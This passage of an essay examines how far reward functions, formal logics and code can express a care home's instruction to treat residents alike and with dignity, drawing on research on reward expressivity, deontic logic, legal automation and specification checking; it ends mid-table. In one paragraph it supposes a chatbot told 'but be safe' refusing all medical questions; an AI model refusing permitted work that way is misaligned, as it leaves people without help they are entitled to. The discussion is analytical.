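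Skalse and Abate show that no other Markov reward would work. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so one return can't be a nonlinear function of the other. The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, and that the two rankings match on every conceivable trajectory. In a particular building, where many trajectories can't happen, a suitable reward may exist, but it might not work in another building.

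Some instructions concern what must remain possible. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to return. Freedom seems to be a value of this kind. If two residents stay in their rooms all afternoon, one with her door unlocked and the other locked in, they spend the afternoon in the same way, but only the first could have gone out.

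For any one building, an ordinary reward can rank policies correctly on such a task, for example by penalising every state from which a resident couldn't get outside. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can do this in all buildings, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. If the lift breaks down, residents can no longer get outside from some states where they previously could. The instruction still means the same thing, but the engineer's list of penalised states now omits those states.

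### When a reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences. The preferences are over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries on those histories. If the discount is allowed to vary with what has just happened, a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

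| Axiom | What it requires | What may violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | Comfort and privacy, if a family can't rank them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Choices and prices that lead in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Fairness by drawing lots |
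| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | A harm that no benefit can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event multiplies the difference between two later outcomes by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Equal treatment, promises, taking turns |

The fifth axiom is the one that rules out the agreement between rooms 4 and 9. If *u* is utility and *t*·*A* means that event *t* happens and then *A*, it says

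$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Under a reward function, earlier events can shrink or remove the difference in value between two later outcomes, but they can't reverse which one is better. But the residents prefer an early visit to room 9 if the visit to room 4 was early, and a late visit if it was late. A promise can likewise make an action right tomorrow that would otherwise have been optional.

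The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence in 1967 with a case much like this one. Two residents deserve an outing equally, and only one can go. The manager doesn't mind which one goes, so by independence she shouldn't mind whether she picks one herself or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. A common reply is that going after a fair toss and going because the manager chose you are different outcomes, and that if the history includes the toss, preferring the coin no longer violates independence.

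Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also violate independence. Suppose the manager wants as many baths as possible, provided that expected overtime stays within two hours. She prefers a plan with 10 baths and one hour of overtime to a plan with 14 baths and three hours, because the second breaks the limit. Now she mixes each plan half and half with a third that has 8 baths and no overtime. The first mixture averages 9 baths and half an hour of overtime, and the second averages 11 baths and an hour and a half. Both are within the limit, so she prefers the second mixture, which reverses her original ranking.

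Continuity fails for anyone who puts safety before everything else. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every plan without it. No single number can represent this preference. If dropping a resident loses a million points and an extra punctual visit earns 1, the program will accept any added risk below one in a million to make the visit. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if the program compares plans on safety first and uses the second number only to break ties.

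Probably few people want this. Two rosters will rarely carry exactly the same risk of a fall, so a program that followed the rule strictly would hardly ever use the second number. Some algorithms for ranked rewards avoid this problem by ignoring small differences in the first number. Carers who say that safety comes first still lift people out of bed every morning, although doing so risks a fall. They may be willing to trade safety for other things at a very high exchange rate, which a single reward can express.

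On transitivity, Bowling and colleagues accept that people often behave irrationally, but distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them. Their theorem assumes that goals can be stated rationally. This distinction would be little help to the student who tried and failed to reconcile his choices between bets with the prices he put on them.

Completeness matters most to the families of the two women who lost their speech. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. If a family thinks that neither the soiled bed nor the unwanted carer is worse, and that they aren't equally bad either, any reward function will add a ranking the family never made.

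Ordinary translation sometimes forces such additions too. Abel and Ho mention that speakers of Turkic languages must always mark grammatically how they learned a fact, for instance by direct experience or from someone else. An English sentence may not include this information, so a translator has to add it. But she has to add only one detail at a time and can often get it from the context, whereas a reward function ranks every pair of policies.

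### When people's principles contradict one another

Around the end of 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems in ethics to argue that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. The theorems concern rankings of possible populations, and the philosopher Derek Parfit described the underlying problem in the 1980s.

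Adding a million people with good lives to a million people with excellent lives doesn't seem to make things worse. Making everyone equally well off, with slightly higher total welfare, then seems to be an improvement. But repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and most people deny that this is better than the original million. No complete and transitive ranking can include all of these judgments.

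Eckersley proposed that machines use uncertain objectives instead. These could be incomplete rankings, or probabilities spread over several complete ones. He also proved lower limits on how much uncertainty the theorems imply.

Adding memory to the state would not remove this difficulty, because the conflict is in the source text. People can hold all these judgments at once and state them in English. A translator can preserve the contradiction in another language, but a reward function has to drop one of the judgments. Eckersley's proposal helps only if the machine can sometimes leave a decision to somebody else. If it must always act and chooses by averaging over the possible rankings, it has a single complete ranking again. The theorems apply equally to a person who must choose between the populations.

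### More expressive languages for goals

If Markov rewards are too limited, an engineer can state the goal in another formal language. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of these languages. It counts one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state. Each language in the table below can express some task that the others can't. The care-home examples only illustrate how each language is used, and some examples would fit more than one language.

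| Language | How it ranks policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised reward | By return, minus a penalty that depends on the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions | Leave it to chance who is washed first |
| Nonlinear reward | By a chosen curve applied to the total reward or to its average | Prefer five certain visits to an even chance of eleven or none |
| Reward machine | By return, with rewards that depend on a finite memory | Give room 9 the slot that room 4 got |
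| Linear temporal logic | By the chance that a formula about the whole history is true | Whenever a resident rings, someone eventually comes |
| Long-run average reward | By the average reward per step over an unlimited future | Judge the home by how it runs once routines settle |

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. For example, a language that lets us assign an arbitrary number to every policy can express every ranking that a reward can. But they suspect that no method could find good policies in general under a language with so few restrictions.

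A more recent table by Abel and Ho lists eleven goal languages and marks eight, including long-run averages, as more expressive than Markov reward. "More expressive" can't mean that each of the eight expresses everything a Markov reward can, because a long-run average ignores a single terrible event that a Markov reward can count.

A reward machine is the most direct remedy for rooms 4 and 9. It has a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. Here it would start in "nothing planned", move to "first visit early" or "first visit late", and give 1 point if the second visit matched the first. This has the same effect as adding the first choice to the state, but the engineer can write the memory separately from the model of the building. The machine could check whether two residents stay within five early visits of each other, but its finite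 memory couldn't hold an exact count that grows without limit.

To remember every choice before the thirtieth visit, the engineer would need about 537 million memory states, but to apply the agreement between rooms 4 and 9 to all thirty residents, she would need only four: nothing planned, all early so far, all late so far, and already unequal. So she needs little memory once someone has said what the value depends on. Whether a resident's late visits last month should affect this morning's roster depends on what "alike" means, which only the residents can say.

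Bowling and colleagues show that memory is also sufficient, in principle, for anyone whose preferences satisfy the first four axioms. If *h* is the history so far and *t* the next event, the engineer can set the reward to the increase in utility that the event brings:

$$r(t;\,h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The fifth axiom is then unnecessary. But the reward depends on everything that has happened, and perhaps no agent with limited memory can compute it.

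Reward models that take text as input already have some of this memory. Subramani and colleagues note that many earlier systems learned to score one transition at a time, an approach that assumes a Markov reward can express the task. A model trained to rate chatbot replies, by contrast, usually scores a whole reply together with the conversation before it. A similar model could take a month of the care home's log as input and give the month a low score because room 4 always got the early slot. It could also account for risk aversion by applying a curve to the month's total.

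A reward model that reads more text still has the other limits. It returns one number, and training raises the average of that number. It will therefore rank every pair of logs and have some exchange rate between falls and punctual visits. A coin toss can't have a higher average score than both of its possible results unless the log records the toss. A log may also show that a resident stayed in all afternoon without showing whether she could have left.

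A machine can still learn some tasks that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for ranked rewards, constraints, risk aversion and some modal tasks. To use these, the engineer must state which rule she wants, such as "help the worst-off first", rather than specify the task through reward numbers alone.

### No such reward, or no known way to write it

An engineer may be unable to state a value as a reward function because no such function exists or because nobody has found it. For rooms 4 and 9, none exists when the state includes no memory, so neither more interviews with the residents nor more training data would help. For the unlocked door, one exists for any given building, but the engineer would have to identify every state that leaves a resident no way out, and do it again whenever the building changed.

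Dignity is probably closer to the second case. If a resident's preferences over entire days satisfied the first four axioms, some function would give each possible day the right number, even though nobody could write it down. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for building a Markov reward from preferences that satisfy all five, but it needs those preferences as input, so it can't supply any she hasn't formed. The theorems on expressive power don't address the difficulty of writing the function down, which comes from vague words, unforeseen exceptions and people's mistakes. Complaints that nobody can put human values into a reward function are often about this difficulty.

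The engineer can sometimes find out which problem she has. She can reduce the building to two residents and two slots, list the rosters they would accept, and run the test by Abel and colleagues. If the test produces a reward, her own attempt was at fault. If it doesn't, she should change the state or the language. She can't use the test for values whose acceptable rosters she can't list. A result for one building also may not hold for several, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

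An engineer who adds memory to the state is much like a translator who borrows a word that the target language lacks. But even with such additions, a single reward would still rank the soiled bed against the unwanted carer.

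## What ordinary language can say that logic and code cannot

In a 1959 essay, the linguist Roman Jakobson claimed that people can convey anything they know or can think about in any existing language. If a language has no word for something, its speakers can borrow one, coin one, extend the meaning of an old one, or explain the thing at length. For example, speakers of Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Jakobson made an exception for poetry, because its sound and form are part of what it conveys.

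Jakobson thought languages differ mainly in what they force people to mention. Russian speakers, for example, have to say whether a hired worker was a man or a woman. In English, the care home's manager can write "treat residents alike and respect their dignity" without deciding how alike, in which respects, or what should happen in a fire. A formal rule will produce some roster in each case, so whoever writes the rule settles these questions, knowingly or not.

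The logician Alfred Tarski remarked in his 1933 study of truth that if people can speak meaningfully about anything, they can speak about it in everyday language. That includes the language itself. The manager could add "and tell me if this rule is making anyone miserable", which is about her previous sentence. Tarski thought this freedom was a problem because it also allows "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He proved that a consistent formal language with ordinary logic and enough arithmetic to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true. In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how a formal language can contain its own word for "true" if some sentences are neither true nor false. Tarski's limit probably doesn't matter for the care home, since software can store a rule and count complaints about it without defining truth.

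Code has no equivalent to explaining an unfamiliar word in passing. A translator who meets the Dutch word *gezellig* can keep it, add "cosy, in good company", and carry on with the sentence. An engineer can create a function called `dignity`, but she has to define it in terms the programming language already has. Neither the name nor a comment explaining it changes what the function does.

LaCroix treats compositionality as a defining feature of human language. The meaning of an expression depends on its parts and how they combine, so a limited vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences. He uses this to distinguish human language from animal signals, but it doesn't distinguish English from logic or code, which are also compositional, and usually more strictly. The engineer therefore has no shortage of sentences, but she lacks words whose meaning she can leave for someone else to work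 out later, and the manager's instruction is full of them.

### "Alike"

Nobody would complain that a two-minute difference between waits is unfair, and most people would complain about fifty minutes, but no one can name the minute at which a gap becomes unfair. "Alike" is vague in the philosophical sense, meaning it has borderline cases. To express it in ordinary two-valued logic, the engineer has to draw a line, say at twenty minutes. If the program is also designed to save on staff, it can then do so by letting gaps grow to nineteen minutes.

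Fuzzy logic, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, allows sentences to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The engineer might decide that a wait of *w* minutes is "long" to the degree

$$\mu(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & w \le 10 \\ (w-10)/20 & 10 < w < 30 \\ 1 & w \ge 30 \end{cases}$$

A twenty-minute wait is then long to degree 0.5, and there is no sudden jump from "not long" to "long". But in the usual version of fuzzy logic, "not long" also gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees, so "this wait is long and not long" comes out half true. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this kind of objection in 1975. People who are unsure whether to call a wait long are still sure that it isn't both long and not long. Another fuzzy rule for "and" adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. This rule correctly gives the contradiction a degree of 0,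 but it also gives 0 to "this wait is long and long". Under either rule, the engineer has replaced one sharp cutoff with two, 10 and 30 minutes, and nobody at the home chose either.

"Alike" also leaves open which respects count, as the resident who needs two carers to get out of bed has already shown. The manager presumably means that any difference in treatment must rest on a relevant difference between the residents. This is a claim about all properties of a certain kind. First-order logic, the standard system, lets an engineer generalise about residents but not about their properties. Higher-order logic permits both:

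$$\forall x\, \forall y\, \big[\, \forall P\, (\mathrm{Rel}(P) \rightarrow (Px \leftrightarrow Py)) \rightarrow (Tx \leftrightarrow Ty) \,\big]$$

In words, if residents *x* and *y* have the same relevant properties *P*, then *x* gets treatment *T* exactly when *y* does. The formula captures the structure of the manager's thought better than her own sentence did, but it leaves Rel, the symbol for relevance, undefined. Surely frailty is relevant and hair colour isn't, but someone must decide whether it is relevant that a resident lies awake from four in the morning or frightens the night staff. The manager could use the word "alike" without having thought about either case.

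### "Dignity"

Philosophers such as R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn hold that a thick term, such as "dignity", can be split into a description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. The candidate reward function treats dignity this way. The description is "sends a carer to wash someone who has refused that carer", and the minus sign in front of the 5 represents the attitude.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that such splits may be impossible. He thought an outsider could not predict how people would apply an evaluative word to new cases without at least understanding the concern behind it. People in the home might call it undignified to wash someone with the door open, to call a retired judge "sweetie", or to discuss her bowels over lunch. These acts have no physical feature in common, so only someone who grasps why they offend can extend the list.

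If McDowell is right, any description the engineer writes will only list past offences and won't prevent the program from committing new ones. Training a model on examples avoids the need for a description, because residents can label cases without defining anything. Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people use words like "dignity". Their fluency is some evidence against McDowell's claim, at least for familiar cases, though his argument was about unfamiliar ones.

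### Cases nobody pictured

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out in 1945 that a word may be clear in every case so far and still fail to settle the next one. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody has needed it to. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. People can reduce vagueness by making more precise rules for using a word, but they cannot make rules for possibilities they have never thought of.

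H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, brought the idea into jurisprudence. His 1958 example is a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it's unclear whether it excludes roller skates, bicycles and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied that year that even the plain cases depend on what the rule is for. He asked whether it would forbid veterans from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Hart later argued that rule-makers should want some of this openness, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and don't know how they would trade off their aims in a case they haven't imagined.

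Suppose the care home buys a mechanical bathing chair that a carer can operate by camera from an office, and the carer whom one resident refused is on duty there. Her refusal doesn't settle whether the program has sent him to wash her, so a nurse would ask her. The reward function immediately returns no penalty, because the penalty depends on which carer the program sends to the room, and nothing in the result would show that the question was new. The engineer could write a rule that makes the program stop and consult somebody in novel cases, but the program would then have to recognise novelty using categories she drew up without the chair in mind.

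### What people leave unsaid

When someone on the second floor asks "Has everyone been washed?" at ten in the morning, "everyone" means the people on that floor who wanted a wash that day. In a logical formula, "every" covers everything in the domain, so the engineer must specify the floor, the date and the wish to be washed. Each is easy to add once she thinks of it, but speakers and listeners supply these limits without noticing, so they rarely mention them in an interview.

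Exceptions often go unsaid too. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) notes that many offences allow a defence of necessity, which lets someone break a law to prevent a greater harm, for instance by speeding to hospital with a person who urgently needs care. Designers of automated enforcement have to decide beforehand how the system will respond to every such circumstance. They also have to accept that its sensors will miss some things. A robotic car, for example, might slide through a stop sign on snow and record a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning.

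Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because extra information never cancels a conclusion. If "she has refused him" implies "don't send him", then "she has refused him and the building is on fire" implies it as well. Default logic, published by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter in 1980, removes this obstacle. A rule in it can look like this:

$$\frac{\text{refused}(r, c) \;:\; \neg\,\text{send}(c, r)}{\neg\,\text{send}(c, r)}$$

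In default logic, if resident *r* has refused carer *c*, and nothing known conflicts with keeping the carer away, we can conclude that the program doesn't send him. If a fire alarm then requires every available carer to go to the residents, that conclusion no longer holds, but the rule itself doesn't change. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky has argued that default logic suits American tax statutes, which often state a rule in one place and its exceptions somewhere else.

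Default logic can even represent the disagreement over the soiled bed. Suppose we add another default, that a resident in a soiled bed gets the nearest free carer, and the only free carer is the one she refused. Each default blocks the other. Reiter's logic then permits two sets of conclusions, one in which the carer goes and one in which he doesn't, and doesn't determine which is correct. A reward function could not have kept that question open. But the woman still needs help, so the engineer must either rank the defaults or have the program call a nurse. Default logic lets the engineer add an exception later without rewriting the rule, but it doesn't show which exceptions people have in mind.

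### Four sentences about a missed visit

Sometimes the trouble lies in how a logic connects sentences, and has nothing to do with the words in them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. It translates easily to room 9:

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| The program ought to send a carer at eight | O*s* |
| It ought to be that if the program sends a carer, it messages the resident that one is coming | O(*s* → *m*) |
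| If the program doesn't send a carer, it ought not to message him that one is coming | ¬*s* → O¬*m* |
| The program doesn't send a carer | ¬*s* |

Here *s* means that the program sends a carer, *m* means that it sends the message, and ¬ means "not". In standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, O*p* means that *p* is true in every ideal situation, where everything is as it ought to be. The English sentences are consistent, none of them follows from the other three, and any carer would understand them.

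The logic has a principle that if *p* → *q* ought to be the case and *p* ought to be the case, then so ought *q*. Applied to the top two formulas, it yields an obligation to send the message:

$$Os, \quad O(s \rightarrow m) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; Om$$

The bottom two yield the opposite obligation, by ordinary "if–then" reasoning:

$$\neg s, \quad \neg s \rightarrow O\neg m \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; O\neg m$$

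Standard deontic logic also rules out conflicting obligations, since no ideal situation both contains the message and lacks it. Four sentences that any carer could follow are therefore inconsistent when written in this logic.

The engineer can remove the contradiction by giving the two "if" sentences the same form, but whichever one she rewrites then adds nothing to the manager's other three sentences. Suppose she rewrites the sentence about sending the message as *s* → O*m*. In this logic, an "if–then" formula is automatically true when its "if" part is false, so this one follows from the fact that the program didn't send a carer. Suppose instead she rewrites the sentence about withholding the message as O(¬*s* → ¬*m*). The program sends a carer in every ideal situation, so this formula follows from O*s*. It is also useless as guidance, because the same reasoning proves O(¬*s* → *m*), meaning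 that if nobody is coming, the program ought to tell the resident that somebody is.

This happens because the O operator covers only ideal situations, while the sentence about withholding the message concerns how to behave after something has gone wrong. Philosophers call such a rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. Care homes need many of them, such as apologising for a late visit, reporting a missed dose and telling the family about a fall.

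The usual repair replaces O*p* with a conditional obligation, O(*q* | *p*), which means that *q* holds in the best of the situations where *p* holds. Bengt Hansson worked out a version in 1969. It needs a ranking of all the situations, including the bad ones:

| Carer | Message | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Sent | 1 (best) |
| Sent | Not sent | 2 |
| Not sent | Not sent | 3 |
| Not sent | Sent | 4 (worst) |

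The best row has a carer, so the program ought to send one. Of the rows with a carer, the better one has a message, which gives O(*m* | *s*). Of the rows without a carer, the better one has no message, which gives O(¬*m* | ¬*s*). No carer went, so the program is in the lower half of the table. The sentences don't conflict, and none is redundant, since swapping the bottom two rows makes O(¬*m* | ¬*s*) false without affecting the others.

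With this repair, "no message, given no carer" and "no carer" no longer imply an unconditional "no message", because unconditional obligations still refer to the best row. To turn the ranking into an instruction, the engineer has to say when a fact counts as settled. If a visit is unassigned at half past seven, the right response is to assign it, but at eight, with every carer busy, the right response is to withhold the message. Adding a clock handles this example, though philosophers still disagree about how to treat such cases in general.

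The paradox does not arise for an engineer who uses a reward function. If the four rows have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a program that picks the best available row will withhold the message when nobody can come. Chisholm's sentences therefore count against one popular logic, but they give no reason to think that formal languages in general can't express them. They also show that "if" and "ought" can combine in more than one way, which is hard to see in English.

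### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

A speed limit seems far more precise than "dignity". In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues reported an experiment in turning one into code. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, write programs to count the violations and issue mock tickets, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the American military academy at West Point. The students had two weeks, data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and a second dataset of speed limits.

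The number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in the hour, on a route that had at most two police cars on a given day and often had none.

In an invented example of this, six readings on a road with a 65 mph limit are 64, 66, 67, 64, 66 and 64 mph.

| Counting rule | Tickets |
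|---|---|
| One per reading above the limit | 3 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One per journey | 1 |
| Only for more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

The first three rules are all defensible readings of "do not exceed 65". The fourth follows the practice of police officers, who usually tolerate a small excess. The law could leave open how many offences a minute of speeding contains, because an officer with a speed gun catches a car only once. A program that receives a stream of readings needs a rule for counting them. The experiment also gave drivers a reason to want some tolerance, because the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

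The range overstates how much people disagree about the same text, because the students did not all have the same instructions. Ars Technica reports that one group had to implement the letter of the law, while other students also had a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. The students had no legal training. The researchers thought results could vary widely unless the authorities drafted such a specification and tested the software rigorously. Both steps seem sensible, but whoever drafts the specification must answer the questions the legislature left open, and so adds to the law.

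Involving lawyers in writing legal software does not guarantee that it will apply the law correctly. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into a tool that tells people how the law applies to them. The researchers chose a statute with both definite and indefinite parts. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student, and the other nine had only computer scientists. Even the mixed teams' tools mostly gave incorrect advice and applied standards harsher than the law's. The researchers attribute many of the errors to different habits of reasoning, since computer scientists learn to deduce results from fixed rules and lawyers learn to weigh circumstances. The participants were students working in short sessions, although the researchers note that commercial teams often have short timelines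 too.

### Where formal rules do better

Many scholars conclude that only definite laws belong in software, and they often use tax as an example. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. M++ follows the structure of the law clause by clause, and its design lets people prove things about whether a computation is correct. Formalised mathematics similarly succeeds because mathematicians define their terms before using them. Parts of the care home's work are also definite. For example, the engineer can write "No carer may be in two rooms at once" as a formula without losing any of its meaning.

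Some English sentences gain from the exercise. "All the residents can't be washed before eight" might mean that some will have to wait, or that nobody may be washed that early. The two formulas differ in where the "not" goes:

$$\neg \forall r\, W(r) \qquad\qquad \forall r\, \neg W(r)$$

where *W*(*r*) means that the program has resident *r* washed before eight. The manager may not have noticed that her sentence had two meanings until the engineer asked which formula she wanted. In this case, forcing a decision is a service to her.

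Leaving matters to judgment can also harm people. Hartzog and colleagues want to keep people involved in law enforcement, to review what sensors flag and hear appeals, but they grant that consistent automated decisions can reduce bias and the abuse of discretion. A carer who is free to choose the order of her visits may start with the residents she likes. The manager may have written "alike" to prevent this favouritism, and a rigid rule about waiting times would prevent it better than an appeal to everyone's good sense.

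### Leaving the values in plain text

If English can express so much that formulas can't, the home could skip the translation and give the sentence to a language model. Developers already do something similar when they write principles for chatbots in prose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text" and argues that plain text has too little structure to guide a system reliably.

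In their main example, a system is told to be helpful to users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't specify how passing, learning and honesty relate to one another, so the system relies on patterns in its training data and may resolve the next case differently. They compare this to programming in a language that never checks what kind of data a variable holds.

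When values are written in plain text, engineers have trouble finding faults. If the system gives harmful advice, they can't tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe", or combined the two badly. They also can't predict how it will behave under three principles from how it behaves under two, so adding "but be safe" after an accident may make it refuse all medical questions. People can also write things in plain text that aren't values. A participant who contributes "Family Values" may be declaring membership of a political tribe or summarising a considered view about child welfare, and engineers can't tell which from the text.

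Edelman and colleagues offer these failures mostly as reasoned examples, without measuring how often a current system contradicts itself over a word like "helpful". One could measure this by giving one system the same case in many wordings. They exempt law from their complaint because it comes with precedents, official roles and procedures for interpretation, so they aren't objecting to English as such. The West Point programmers who had only the letter of the law worked without most of that support, and their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would have.

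Edelman and colleagues propose replacing bare text with "thick models of value", which would restrict the form of a value without dictating its content, much as a grammar restricts sentences. For example, a model might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, or might record why one value improves on another. A system could then represent that a resident's privacy matters as part of being treated as an adult, which neither a ranking of options nor a slogan can do. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical", with few working implementations.

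One cited implementation, the values card from Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews, still consists of English phrases. A card for the manager's instruction might list "moments when a resident is spoken about as if she weren't there" as something for carers to attend to. That is much more specific than "respect their dignity", but a carer or a program would still have to judge whether chatting about a resident's grandchildren while washing her was one of those moments.

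## How translations are checked, and whether people can read formal specifications

Whether the care home gives its program a values card, a logical formula or a reward function, somebody has to confirm that it matches what the residents meant. Clients who commission translations need the same kind of check, and they usually get it from a second person who knows both languages.

### Bilingual readers, back-translation and scores

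A bilingual checker compares the translation with the original and marks omissions, additions and changes of meaning. She can also notice that a phrase is accurate but rude. A client who can't find one, or who wants to see the evidence herself, may ask for a back-translation. A second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back into the client's language, and the client compares the result with the original.

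The psychologist Richard Brislin studied back-translation in 1970 with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages. He concluded that researchers could show that two versions were equivalent by studying how people responded to each. He also warned that a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is bad, for instance because both translators misunderstand a word in the same way.

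Suppose the manager writes, "Residents who need two carers will eventually move to the ground floor." The first translator translates "eventually" as *eventueel*, a similar-looking Dutch word that means "possibly". The second translator makes the same mistake in reverse and writes "eventually". The two English texts are identical, so the manager approves a translation that tells Dutch-speaking families their relatives might move.

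A back-translation can also match the original when the translation is poor. A skilled back-translator may repair a clumsy sentence without thinking, because they can tell what it was supposed to mean. A translation that keeps English word order is easy to turn back into English, even though other readers will find it hard to read.

Automatic scores make the comparison faster but can miss what matters. A simple score counts shared words. Precision *P* is the share of words in the back-translation that also appear in the original, recall *R* is the share of the original's words that reappear, and the score combines them:

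$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the original is "Residents may refuse any carer", two possible back-translations score as follows:

| Back-translation | *P* | *R* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents may not refuse any carer | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| People living here can turn down whichever carer they like | 1/10 | 1/5 | 0.13 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning scores much higher. Newer metrics use neural networks to compare meanings, which should help with a pair like this, but people still have to check how reliable those metrics are.

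*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) combines several of these methods. The researchers used language models to translate seven English collections of test questions for AI systems into 11 languages. Some of the questions are harmful requests that a system should refuse, so a translator who softens the wording spoils the test. The researchers screened the translations with a quality score, a comparison of meanings, back-translation by an unrelated system, and a language model acting as judge.

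When the judge saw both versions, it rated 99.6% of translations as preserving the intent or the mathematics. But when it classified each version separately as harmful or benign, it called the translation benign for 6.7% of the requests it had called harmful in English. Some of these changes must be the judge's errors, because it agreed with the original labels on only 88.7% of the English requests. A further check found 274 items, 1.2% of those audited, that were still in English although they had passed every format test. Back-translation could easily miss these, because untranslated English may come back unchanged.

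Al Sahili and colleagues say that such signals can pick out items for review but do not replace assessment by bilingual people. They did not yet have verified results from such an assessment. So translators, too, sometimes work without a checker, although in this case there are people who read both English and Polish, and the researchers know what to ask them.

### Who could check a reward function

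In the care home, a nurse who learned the notation or an engineer who knew the residents well could act as the bilingual checker.

The home could also try back-translation, with a second engineer explaining the reward function to the residents in English. A penalty's name could cause the same trouble as *eventueel*. If the second engineer finds a penalty called `dignity`, she may tell the residents that the program protects dignity, and they will recognise their own word. She could report the size of each penalty instead, but most residents couldn't work out from that who would wash them on Tuesday.

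Someone who knows Dutch can understand a Dutch sentence by reading it, but someone who has read every number in a reward function may still not know what it means. Abel and Ho take a reward function's meaning to be the ranking of policies it produces, so a reader has to predict what a program that maximises the total reward will do to find out what the function means.

The candidate reward function for the care home contains a mistake that is easy to miss without this check. It gives 1 point at each time step for every resident who is getting help at the time they chose. Suppose a time step lasts five minutes and help that starts on time counts until it ends. Ignoring the discount, a fifteen-minute wash earns 3 points and a forty-minute wash earns 8. If nobody else is waiting, the program will choose the slowest carer in the building. The error appears only in the total, because each point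 seems deserved by itself: it's good for a resident to get help when she wants it.

Serena Booth, Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2023 that experts make mistakes of this kind. They watched reinforcement learning practitioners design rewards for a simple simulated task. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation, although the learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, and some of their reward functions did not describe the task correctly. They also adjusted their rewards by trial and error until one algorithm learned well, which can produce a reward that fails with a different one.

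These experts wrote their own reward functions rather than checking other people's. Most experiments on reading formal specifications have used temporal logic, which looks more like language than a list of numbers does.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". Engineers use it to state requirements for software and robots. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people read it. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

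The 29 researchers tested had all used the logic before, and most specialized in formal methods, the field that applies logic to software design. They got 15% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 28% wrong when translating English into formulas. Students on an applied logic course got about 23% and 47% wrong, respectively.

The table restates three of the errors for the care home.

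| Formula, in words | Mistaken reading | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
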